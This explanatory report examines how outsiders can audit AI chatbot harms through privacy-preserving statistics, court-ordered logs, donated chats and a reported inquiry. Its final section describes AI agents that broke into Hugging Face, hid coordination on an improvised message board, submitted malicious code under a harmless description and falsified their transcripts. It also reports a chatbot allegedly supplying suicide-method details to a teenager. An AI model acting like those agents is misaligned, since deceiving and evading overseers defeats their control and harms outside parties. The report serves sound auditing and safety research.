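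The standard deviation of this noise is √2/ε, or about 14 people when ε is 0.1. That is negligible for a count of 1.2 million, so OpenAI could publish its weekly counts with a strong privacy guarantee. The same noise would make the count for a cluster of 20 people nearly useless.

The noise also grows with the number of counts. If researchers want 100 overlapping counts of the same people and the total ε must not exceed 1, the simplest approach is to give each count an ε of 0.01. The noise in each count then has a standard deviation of about 141 people, enough to obscure many of the small clusters that make Clio informative.

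Minimum cluster sizes protect privacy less than noise does. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the company hides the high-frustration figure, readers can work out that exactly one conversation falls in that category. With differential privacy, the added noise would make that conclusion unreliable.

Written descriptions are harder to protect than numbers because nobody can add a small random error to a sentence. Tamkin and colleagues give this as their reason for not using differential privacy. A system could still use differential privacy by publishing noisy counts of common keywords and having a model write each description from those alone, since further processing of a protected result does not weaken the privacy guarantee. The descriptions would be vaguer, however. From the keywords "sleep", "tablets"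 and "dose", for example, a reader could not tell whether people had asked about insomnia or an overdose.

Annamalai and colleagues name URANIA as a system for analysing chats that offers formal privacy guarantees. Any system with such guarantees has to sacrifice detail about small groups, so rare failures are the first thing an auditor would miss.

### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to study how often Claude might lead people to false beliefs, to moral judgments that are not their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. They call all three disempowerment. A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so they mainly measured the potential for these outcomes. For example, they rated the potential to distort a user's view of reality as severe if Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot.

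The researchers randomly sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233 from none to severe on the potential for each kind of disempowerment and on four risk factors, including the user's vulnerability. Where it rated the potential for disempowerment moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message that Claude had written.

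| Finding | Share of conversations | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 |
| Severe vulnerability | About 0.3% | 5,000 |

Severe potential to distort moral judgments or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of these distortions. The share was less than 1% for conversations about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. An outsider without the logs could not have measured any of these shares.

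The study also shows that customer satisfaction is a poor guide to this kind of harm. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. The same was true of conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they had not noticed anything wrong.

To look for a trend, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, especially from about June 2025. But the people who give ratings may have changed over the year, and Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any particular model.

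The study's figures have the same weakness as OpenAI's. The 95% confidence interval for adopted beliefs, 0.045% to 0.052%, accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes by the rating model, which the researchers tested on only 50 conversations. The model's rating matched a person's exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time.

About 1% of the conversations that passed the first stage received a severe rating for distorting beliefs. If the rating model wrongly gave that rating to 1% of the harmless conversations among these, nearly all of the severe ratings could be false alarms. Fifty conversations are too few to rule out an error rate that low. Even if the model had made no such mistake in any of them, the rule of three would put the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate at about 6%.

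Some errors make the figures too low. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, the first stage wrongly discarded about 12% of those with a moderate or severe problem. Sharma and colleagues also think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound, because many people who regret taking Claude's advice never return to the conversation to mention it. That is plausible, but it assumes fewer false alarms than missed cases, and the researchers checked the software used to detect actual harm against only a handful of examples. They caution that the results "should not be interpreted as providing high-precision estimates".

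### Studies designed by outsiders

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which the company let outsiders choose the research questions. The participants were a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies that outsiders had run on an AI company's own usage data.

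Each group wrote its own questions. Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations per group from April and May 2026, and returned totals and cluster descriptions but no conversations. By contract, Anthropic could review the work only for privacy, accuracy, confidential business information and material that could help people break its rules. The researchers could publish unflattering results. The Stanford group found that more than half of conversations involved consequential tasks, although earlier research had suggested that people mostly do such tasks themselves.

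Anthropic chose what to withhold. It altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of each group's clusters, covering 3.0% to 4.3% of conversations, and gave the researchers brief reasons. Some of these clusters described how users had got around Claude's safeguards. Withholding them is reasonable, but an auditor would need them to judge how well the safeguards work. Anthropic also dropped one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading answers.

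The wording of researchers' questions matters because Claude, if asked to name a problem in each conversation, will name one even where there is none. Cluster descriptions can also exaggerate, for example by calling ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic therefore warns that clusters cannot support strong claims about how common a harm is. It recommends using fixed categories for such claims, with an option for conversations in which nothing notable happened.

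The researchers could not read the conversations to catch such errors. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but people use chatbots more casually there, and some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude's data. METR had Claude estimate how long programming tasks would take a person, and could check those estimates against known times from an earlier study of developers. The two were correlated, but auditors have no similar record of which users were really suicidal.

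The pilot was an advance, because a company that sets all the questions can avoid the awkward ones. But Anthropic still drew the samples, ran the software and produced the totals, and the outside groups could not confirm that the totals were right.

### Ways to check the count itself

Outsiders could go further by re-running the classifier, planting test conversations, or inspecting a confidential sample. The pilot included none of these checks, and outsiders would need the company's help with the last two.

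Re-running a classifier is easiest if the company publishes it. Sharma and colleagues released their prompts and rating scales, so anyone can apply them to public conversations and compare the ratings with those of human experts. This would estimate the error rates far better than 50 conversations can. But the rates could differ for Claude's users, as the trouble with WildChat suggests.

A shared classifier would also make companies' counts comparable. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) provides an open one for suicide risk. A model answers up to 35 questions about a conversation, most of them yes or no, such as whether the chatbot neglected an important step. Clinicians using the same questions agreed with one another, with a chance-corrected score of 0.77, and the model agreed with them about as well.

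The researchers designed it for simulated users but point out that it also works on real conversations. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each ran it on random samples of their logs every six months, readers could compare the companies and follow changes over time. Readers would still have to trust each company to choose the sample fairly and report the result honestly.

An auditor could test the company's own software by writing conversations that clearly should or should not count and checking how the software labels them, much as regulators send prepared samples to medical laboratories. Sending them through ordinary accounts would be inefficient. If a company samples 250,000 of 100 million conversations, each has a 1 in 400 chance of selection, so an auditor who planted 1,000 could expect only two or three to be included. Anthropic makes a similar point about attackers, whose planted conversations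 would have to be selected by random sampling. It would be better for the company to let the auditor add test conversations directly to the sample and then subtract them from the published count.

If the software caught 160 of 200 planted crisis conversations, its sensitivity would be about 80%, give or take six percentage points. An auditor would need far more conversations to check the false-positive rate. By the rule of three, showing that it is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms. Invented conversations, like simulated users, may also be less subtle than real ones, and so easier to classify.

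Reading real conversations under a confidentiality agreement would avoid that weakness. Suppose a company's software has flagged 1,500 of a million conversations, or 0.15%. An auditor reads 400 of the flagged conversations and judges 300 to be real cases, which suggests that about 1,125 of the 1,500 are real. The auditor then reads 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations and finds no missed cases. By the rule of three, the software has missed at most about 300 cases. The true share is therefore between roughly 0.11% and 0.14%, ignoring the sampling error from reading only 400 of the flagged conversations.

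The drawback is that an outside auditor would read more than 10,000 private conversations, nearly all of them from people who were not in crisis. Anthropic ruled this out in its pilot, where no outside researcher saw a raw conversation. The auditor could read fewer if a second, more sensitive classifier first picked out the conversations most likely to contain missed cases, but would still have to read some of the rest.

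The auditor would also need to know that the sample was random. The company could first commit to a coded list of all its conversations, as in the cryptographic commitments for model weights, and the auditor could then choose entries at random. This would prevent the company from swapping awkward conversations for harmless ones once the auditor had chosen, but the company could still leave some off the list. The company would also have to keep the selected conversations until the auditor had finished, even if it normally deleted them sooner.

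## Conversations released by courts and donated by users

Courts can force a company to hand over conversations, and users can share their own chats without asking the company. The main example of a court doing this is a copyright case in New York, in which The New York Times and other news organisations accuse OpenAI of training its models on their articles and letting ChatGPT reproduce them. In May 2024, they asked OpenAI for the chat logs related to their work.

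Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who manages the exchange of evidence, issued two orders that press summaries often merge. In May 2025, she ordered OpenAI to stop deleting logs, but didn't give anyone access to them. In November 2025, she ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations, which excluded deleted chats. TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree* combined the two, wrongly reporting that a court had ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to hand over more than 20 million logs that users had deleted.

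### The order to preserve logs

The publishers worried that evidence was disappearing as users deleted their chats. At a hearing in January 2025, Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. OpenAI pointed to its users' wishes and to privacy laws around the world.

By May, OpenAI had not told the court whether it would take such steps voluntarily. Wang's *Order* of 13 May 2025 therefore directed it to "preserve and segregate" all logs that it would have deleted from then on, until the court decided otherwise. This covered chats that users had deleted and chats that privacy laws might require OpenAI to delete. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused in a further *Order* (2025) three days later. In its objection, OpenAI argued that users own their conversations and that the publishers wanted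 it to disregard users' decisions for "tactical leverage in a commercial dispute".

Such an order can stop a company from destroying logs that an investigator might need a year after an incident, though it doesn't give an auditor access to them.

### The order to produce 20 million conversations

OpenAI compresses old conversations and stores them offline, where they can be searched only by limited information such as their date. According to OpenAI's memorandum of November 2025, finding every chat that mentions "The New York Times" would require decompressing billions of conversations. The two sides therefore agreed to use a sample. The publishers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers then asked the court for 120 million before accepting OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

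In August 2025, the publishers chose nearly 20 million conversations from a list of metadata OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then began decompressing them and removing information that could identify users. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes temporary chats, deleted chats and chats by ChatGPT Enterprise customers.

The sides then disagreed about who would search the sample. OpenAI wanted to run search terms and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' articles. The publishers had estimated that there were 200 to 1,200 of these, or 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample. OpenAI argued that producing the rest would expose the private lives of millions of people who had nothing to do with the case, including people drafting intimate letters or asking about their immigration status. The publishers called this concern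 "simply a pretext" in a letter to the court (2025), and described access to the logs through a remote secure environment.

Wang sided with the publishers in her *Order* of 7 November. She wrote that OpenAI had failed to explain why the case's existing protective order and the removal of identifying details were not enough to protect its users. She also cited *Concord v. Anthropic*, a case brought by music publishers, in which another court had ordered Anthropic to produce an entire sample of 5 million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered that sample, so the other court never had to weigh users' privacy against a forced release of whole conversations.

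OpenAI asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to overturn the order, and in an updated memorandum in December 2025 it asked him to overturn two later orders as well. Stein upheld Wang's decision on 5 January 2026. Mondaq (2026) describes the ruling as a significant victory for the publishers and authors in the 16 combined lawsuits. Stein wrote that Wang had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests against the relevance of the documents" (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). A district judge can set aside such an order only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law, so Stein did not have to decide whether he would have issued the same order.

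OpenAI's proposal might have excluded little useful evidence about copyright, because software can compare replies with articles word for word. It would have excluded much more about a subject like suicide, where search terms miss people who only hint at what they mean.

The publishers obtained the logs under a strict confidentiality order to assess how often ChatGPT copies or replaces their journalism. A psychiatrist who wanted to study the same 20 million conversations for signs of distress would have no right to see them.

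### What 20 million conversations can measure

If something happens in one conversation per million, a random sample of 20 million conversations will contain about 20 examples. The table shows how many examples an auditor could expect at other frequencies, and how much that number would vary by chance.

| True frequency | Expected number in the sample | Range in about 95% of samples |
|---|---|---|
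| 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,912 to 2,088 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 400 | 361 to 439 |
| 1 in 1 million | 20 | 12 to 29 |
| 1 in 10 million | 2 | 0 to 5 |

With this sample, an auditor who could recognise the failures would easily tell a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 50,000, which they could not do with test prompts alone.

In arguing about the size of the sample, OpenAI relied on Cochran's formula, which statisticians use to decide how many cases to draw:

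n = z² × p(1 − p) / e²

Here n is the sample size, p is the expected share, e is the acceptable margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Estimating a share near 50% to within one percentage point takes only 9,604 cases. Rare events need far more, because the margin has to be smaller than the share. For an event that occurs in one conversation per million, 20 million conversations give a margin of error of about 44% of that share. The 120 million conversations that the publishers wanted would have reduced it to 18%, and the 1.4 billion they originally wanted to about 5%.

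OpenAI's expert searched the sample and found 24 cases in which ChatGPT had reproduced text verbatim, or 1.2 per million, according to the company's brief, as reported by PPC Land, a marketing news site. If the sample was random, the true rate was probably between 0.8 and 1.8 per million. According to the brief, the publishers' own experts found a similar rate, 1.1 per million for The Times and the Daily News group. The agreement is impressive because the experts worked for opposing sides. But both figures cover only verbatim copying, and they would be higher if they included close paraphrase.

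OpenAI resisted producing the full sample but now uses the low rate in its defence. The same rate can also sound high, because it would mean about 1,200 copied passages in a billion conversations.

Crises are harder to count than copied articles because an auditor has no list of known texts to match. Suppose a chatbot encourages suicide in one conversation per million, and the auditor's software finds every case but also flags one harmless conversation in 100,000. In a sample of 20 million conversations, the software would flag about 20 real cases and 200 false alarms. A clinician could read all 220, which would expose far fewer people's conversations than reading the whole sample.

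In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). An outsider can estimate how well a filter works in ordinary use by comparing logs from before and after it was introduced. The same comparison would be valuable for a filter meant to protect people in crisis, though changes in the model or in who uses the product could also explain a change in how often harmful responses appear.

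### Gaps in the sample and the fight over sanctions

The court foresaw that the sample could be skewed because deleted chats might differ from surviving ones. A *Proposed Order* on sampling from June 2025 records its hypothetical that people who use ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might delete the evidence. People might also delete chats about suicide out of shame or fear that a relative will read them. If users deleted half of those chats and a tenth of all others, the share of chats about suicide in the surviving logs would be only 56% of the true share.

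The sample is also too old to show how OpenAI's current models behave, since it ends in November 2024, months before the company released GPT-5.

The publishers now dispute whether OpenAI produced the sample honestly. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations and hid that it already had large, searchable collections of de-identified logs. They also allege that it replaced millions of the conversations they had selected and removed so much text that the sample became unusable. Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*, a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the alleged number of redactions as 19 billion. That would average about 950 per conversation. The report also mentions two earlier collections, of about 10 million and 78 million conversations, that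 OpenAI allegedly failed to disclose.

These are one side's claims, and OpenAI calls them "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in Crane-Newman's *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI*. Crane-Newman writes for the New York Daily News, one of the plaintiffs. On a related point, Wang criticised OpenAI in the court's *Opinion and Order* (2026), finding that the employee OpenAI chose to testify about copied text was not sufficiently prepared, and that his answers and the accompanying objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning.

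In August 2026, OpenAI asked the court to reject the sanctions, which could bar it from relying on the sample. Moreno (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* that OpenAI denied violating a preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search for copyrighted material. By 2 November, the court had not ruled on summary judgment (a decision without a trial), according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

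Even a court order therefore left OpenAI in charge of retrieving and redacting the evidence. An auditor who relied on a company in this way would want to compare some of the redacted conversations with the originals and check that every selected conversation had arrived. Litigation is also slow. The publishers first asked for logs in May 2024 and won the final argument about the sample 20 months later.

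### One teenager's conversations over seven months

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their filings quote from months of his conversations with ChatGPT. According to the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that advised the family's lawyers, he began using the chatbot for homework in late 2024 and gradually came to confide in it.

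The family alleges that he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in December and began asking about methods, and that the chatbot supplied details. They also allege that after a suicide attempt in March, he asked how to hide the marks and received advice (Fortune, 2025). According to the complaint, the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. In a filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also argued that the full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused his death, and that he had described risk factors dating from several years before he used it.

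Both accounts could be partly right, because a chatbot can urge someone to get help on many days and give dangerous advice on others. An auditor who saw only one of the better conversations would have passed the product. The full record also shows whether the chatbot's answers changed as his trust grew and whether details it had stored about him affected later replies.

The record can also show what the company's own software detected. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm. PPC Land's report on the lawsuit adds that 181 of them scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. It also says that no safeguard ended the conversations or directed Adam to human help, which conflicts with OpenAI's account. One message with a score of 50% is weak evidence of danger, but 181 messages above that score from one person over seven months are much stronger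 evidence, which a system that judges each message separately would miss.

Other counts in the filings are less informative. Tech Policy Press reports the family's allegation that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. But a reply that pleads with someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide, and a long reply may do so several times. OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals has a similar flaw, because it doesn't show how many replies lacked a referral they should have contained. The public filings include only excerpts, so readers can't use them to work out what either count means.

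A random sample of conversations would rarely contain a story like this one. Suppose a company has stored 10 billion conversations and an auditor samples 20 million, or 1 in 500. For a user with 300 conversations, the chance that the sample includes at least two of them is only 12%. To study how relationships with a chatbot develop, the auditor would have to sample users and read each one's whole history. That would intrude more on their privacy, because a person is easier to identify from months of conversations than from a single chat, even without a name.

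Researchers can't estimate how often such conversations happen from one record, however detailed. This one became public because Adam died and his parents sued, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many users had similar conversations. The record alone also can't show whether ChatGPT made his death more likely. To determine that, researchers would need comparable histories from people at similar risk who survived, including some who confided in a chatbot and some who did not.

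### WildChat and other donated conversations

Researchers can also get chats without a lawsuit by asking users for them. The best-known collection is WildChat, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. They gave people free access to ChatGPT through their own website in exchange for permission to collect and release the conversations, and gathered about a million. Anyone can read them, so researchers can check one another's work, which they can't do with the logs in the copyright case.

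An offer like this attracts people who want free access or do not want an account, and they know that strangers may read what they write. The Center for Humane Technology adds that people eager to share their transcripts may not be typical, that their reasons for sharing them are unclear, and that many of the conversations are with obsolete models.

Other researchers ask people to upload their past chats. These chats come from the real product, so they include any effect of its memory, and they may span months. But recruiting donors is slow and expensive, and the groups are usually small.

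Some of these groups consist entirely of people who report that a chatbot harmed them, like those whose transcripts Moore and colleagues used in DelusionEval. Such transcripts are useful for studying how a chatbot responds once a delusion has taken hold, and for finding kinds of bad replies that testers had not thought of. But they can't be used to estimate how many users are harmed, because everyone in such a group reports harm.

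Donors may also reveal more than they intend. ShareGPT, another open collection, was withdrawn because it contained social security numbers and other personal details, according to *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025). People also write about their partners, patients and colleagues, who have not agreed to the donation.

### How selection bias changes a rate

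Selection bias arises when the people in a sample differ from the population in a way that affects the result. Suppose a chatbot has a million users and 1% of them, or 10,000, have had a conversation that reinforced a delusion. If 5% of those users and 0.5% of the other 990,000 donate their chats, researchers receive chats from 500 affected users and 4,950 others. Affected users then make up 9.2% of donors, although they are 1% of all users.

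In general:

observed share = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

Here p is the true share, and k is the donation rate among affected users divided by the rate among everyone else. The table uses p = 1%.

| Affected users' likelihood of donating, compared with others | Observed share |
|---|---|
| Ten times as likely | 9.2% |
| Twice as likely | 2.0% |
| Equally likely | 1.0% |
| Half as likely | 0.5% |
| One-tenth as likely | 0.1% |

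The bias could go either way. Someone who is angry with a chatbot company may be keen to donate. Someone who is embarrassed, or still believes the delusion, may not be, and people who have died cannot donate.

Recruiting more donors does not solve the problem. With 5,450 donors, the 95% confidence interval around 9.2% runs from about 8.4% to 9.9%. Ten times as many donors would narrow it to between 8.9% and 9.4%, still far from 1%. Researchers can correct for age or sex by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but only because they know how common those characteristics are in the whole population. They don't know how many non-donors have had delusional conversations, which is what they are trying to find out.

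Comparisons between products can still be correct if the bias is the same for each. Suppose 1% of one chatbot's users and 2% of another's are affected, and affected users of both are ten times as likely to donate as other users. Affected users then make up 9.2% and 16.9% of donors, so the ranking is still correct. But if a widely reported lawsuit against the safer chatbot makes its affected users 20 times as likely to donate, while the other's are only five times as likely, the shares become 16.8% and 9.3%, and the safer chatbot looks worse.

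### Biobank and Sentinel as models

In August 2026, the Center for Humane Technology proposed two ways to give researchers better data, and recommended pursuing both. One is a much larger system for donating chats, with tools that would remove personal details and let people share their data with trusted researchers with one click. The other is a shared system that would let researchers query the logs of all the leading AI companies.

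The group draws inspiration from medicine. UK Biobank follows the health of half a million volunteers, and approved researchers anywhere in the world can study the data. In the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s Sentinel System, confidential records stay with the hospitals and insurers that hold them, and researchers send queries and receive only the answers.

Biobank is a promising model for donation because it follows people over time. If volunteers agreed to share their future chats before anything went wrong, a bad experience could not be their reason for joining. That would remove the most obvious source of bias, although cautious or secretive people would still stay away. Researchers could also link the chats to questionnaires about loneliness or health, as the Center for Humane Technology suggests, to see what happened to people as well as what they typed.

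Such a project would have to be large. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If volunteers resembled those users, about 750 out of half a million would show such signs in a given week, compared with only 15 out of 10,000. If each of the half-million volunteers had 300 conversations a year, the archive would grow by 150 million conversations in that time, several times the size of the sample in the copyright case.

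Sentinel's approach avoids donor bias because a query can cover everyone who uses a product. It also exposes less private data, particularly if the system adds noise to its answers to achieve differential privacy. Anthropic's pilot worked similarly for three research groups, but Anthropic set the terms. The Center for Humane Technology notes that such partnerships are temporary, depend on contacts inside the company, and may make researchers hesitate to publish unflattering results. A common system would let a researcher ask every company the same question and compare the answers.

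The analogy is imperfect because the hospitals and insurers in Sentinel hold records about drugs that other companies make, so they have little reason to hide side effects. An AI company would be answering questions about its own product, so someone would have to verify the answers. AI companies would also have to agree to take part unless a law compelled them, as European rules already compel large online platforms to give researchers access to some data.

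### Whether users would agree

Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents considered these conversations more sensitive than emails or social media posts, but 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, and 35% had discussed their finances. On average, respondents doubted that their conversations would remain private.

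The researchers also showed each person 30 short scenarios in which somebody shared their ChatGPT conversations, and asked how appropriate or worrying each one was. They randomly varied seven details, including who received the chats, for what purpose, and whether the user had consented. Consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details made people significantly more accepting. The recipient and the purpose had no detectable effect, though recipients ranged from universities to insurance companies and purposes from studying AI's risks to personalised advertising.

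Academics therefore can't assume that a good cause will persuade people, although a survey of 300 may have missed small differences. The result is more encouraging for a donation scheme with careful consent and anonymisation. The production order in the copyright case required anonymisation but not the users' consent, so it addressed only some of what respondents cared about.

The survey does not show how many people would donate, because people's behaviour often differs from their stated views on privacy, as the respondents' own use of ChatGPT shows. It also did not cover a system like Sentinel, since every scenario involved sharing the conversations themselves. Some people who would object to a stranger reading their chats might accept a computer that only counts them.

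People's reluctance to donate their chats affects accuracy as well as ethics, because the fewer who agree, the more donors may differ from other users. A Sentinel-style query could measure that difference. If a company ran the same classifier on the chats of donors and of a random sample of all users, and found signs of delusion in 4% of donors but 2% of users, researchers would know that people with these signs were about twice as common in the donated archive as among users overall. They could then adjust their estimates without reading conversations from anyone who had not agreed to donate.

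## The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running programs, instead of only replying to a user. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test called ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the breach on 21 July. Eight days later, it announced that METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit AI safety group, would assess the agents' behavior.

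These investigators were invited to see OpenAI's records, while the publishers in the copyright case needed a court order. The investigators also needed only a reliable record because they were studying a single event. Measuring how often a chatbot fails takes many trials. If the logs show that agents attacked Hugging Face, the attack happened, even if the same agents would behave differently given the same tasks again.

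### The terms of the inquiry

Two investigators came from METR and one from Redwood. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists the seven questions they agreed on with OpenAI on 29 July. Six were which models took part, what instructions they had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned about it, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. The seventh, added at OpenAI's request, was whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour.

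The agreement did not cover whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. METR had wanted a wider scope and had just called for inquiries into both the motives behind such misbehaviour and how training and deployment had given rise to those motives, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

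The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and could read the agents' logs only there, according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express. They spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

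The investigators could not prompt the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. They therefore had less than black-box access to the main model, but far more records than an outside tester of ChatGPT sees.

### The messages and transcripts

The agents had found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal system. OpenAI gave the investigators 1.2 million entries from this improvised message board, most of them fragments of files. When pieced together, the entries formed more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI also supplied about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. With both sets of records, the investigators could trace a message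 to the agent that wrote it and read the reasoning that led up to it. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board by 13 July and that about 700 had joined the attack.

Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days. Many ran to millions of tokens, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours to read two million. Wijk and colleagues therefore relied on AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model. They ran 12 searches across the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people. The model picked out relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents read the top-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and the investigators checked what they could by hand.

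GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the attackers, making up about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk told reporters that the model's analysis was "very credulous" towards the agents it was reading about. One agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. An early search for deception also missed that some agents had falsified their transcripts. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them but could not rule it out. Online commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* asked whether the team could have used another company's model, which would have been less likely to share the attackers' biases.

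An inquiry into one person's conversations with a chatbot would mostly avoid this problem, because a clinician could read them all.

### Testing whether the logs were complete

At first, OpenAI chose the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much this search had missed, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcript each one came from. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and also failed to trace most of the messages. It then invited the team back and supplied all of the two models' ExploitGym transcripts from the week of the attack that mentioned the board.

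| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI selected them | Messages traced to an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later 285 | Signs of the intrusion | Not tested |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The same set | 25% of about 300 messages on the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Any mention of the message board, plus the earlier set | 99 of 100 messages on any subject |

The larger set changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. Cotra said the investigators did not understand the complex way the agents had organised themselves until their last day. A report written after the two days that OpenAI first offered would have missed both findings.

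The investigators estimate that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages. The last result in the table supports this estimate, but the sample alone is slightly less conclusive because, with 99 of 100 messages traced, the 95% confidence interval starts at 94.6%. The transcripts also have gaps, because some break off early and others lost a stretch when the agent's computing environment reset. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

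This test works because the messages and the transcripts are separate records, so checking one against the other can reveal gaps. An auditor of a chatbot company could run a similar test by collecting conversations directly from a random group of users and checking that each appears in the company's logs. But the message-board test cannot reveal agents that left no messages on the board. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, and the investigators did not closely examine OpenAI's estimate that this board held at least 95% of the messages sent through the shared system.

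### Records that were lost or falsified

The investigators could not examine an earlier message board that agents had used in June, because OpenAI had erased it on 6 July when it replaced the shared system after an outage. They saw one transcript from before that date and otherwise had only OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

The surviving records were not fully reliable either. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, an agent had made the log show a false result for a command. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a more skilful falsification would be harder to spot. The copy of the message board dates from 20 July. According to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator rights over machines that ran the board by 19 July, so they could have changed or deleted messages before the copy was made. The investigators thought this unlikely,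 but they had no transcripts from those last days.

An online commentary, *The agents used better integrity primitives*, points out that the transcripts gave no times for individual actions. The investigators had to reconstruct the times, and OpenAI retrieved only 20 exact ones to check their method against. Readers also have to take OpenAI's word that it removed nothing from the transcripts.

A company could make later tampering detectable by giving an outside body a cryptographic commitment to each day's logs, like the commitments proposed for model weights. This would not expose entries that were false when first recorded, as in the 96 transcripts. To check for those, an investigator needs records from another party. For example, Hugging Face reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts show the agents losing access that day.

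### From actions to motives

Logs record what an agent did and wrote, but investigators have to infer its motive. Wijk and colleagues quote some of the agents' reasoning word for word, put paraphrases in curly brackets and doubtful readings in angle brackets, and say when an explanation is a guess. Early on 12 July, for example, many agents stopped at the same moment. The investigators think something external shut them down, because they had not seen the agents discuss a shared deadline, but they did not check the ends of the transcripts to confirm this.

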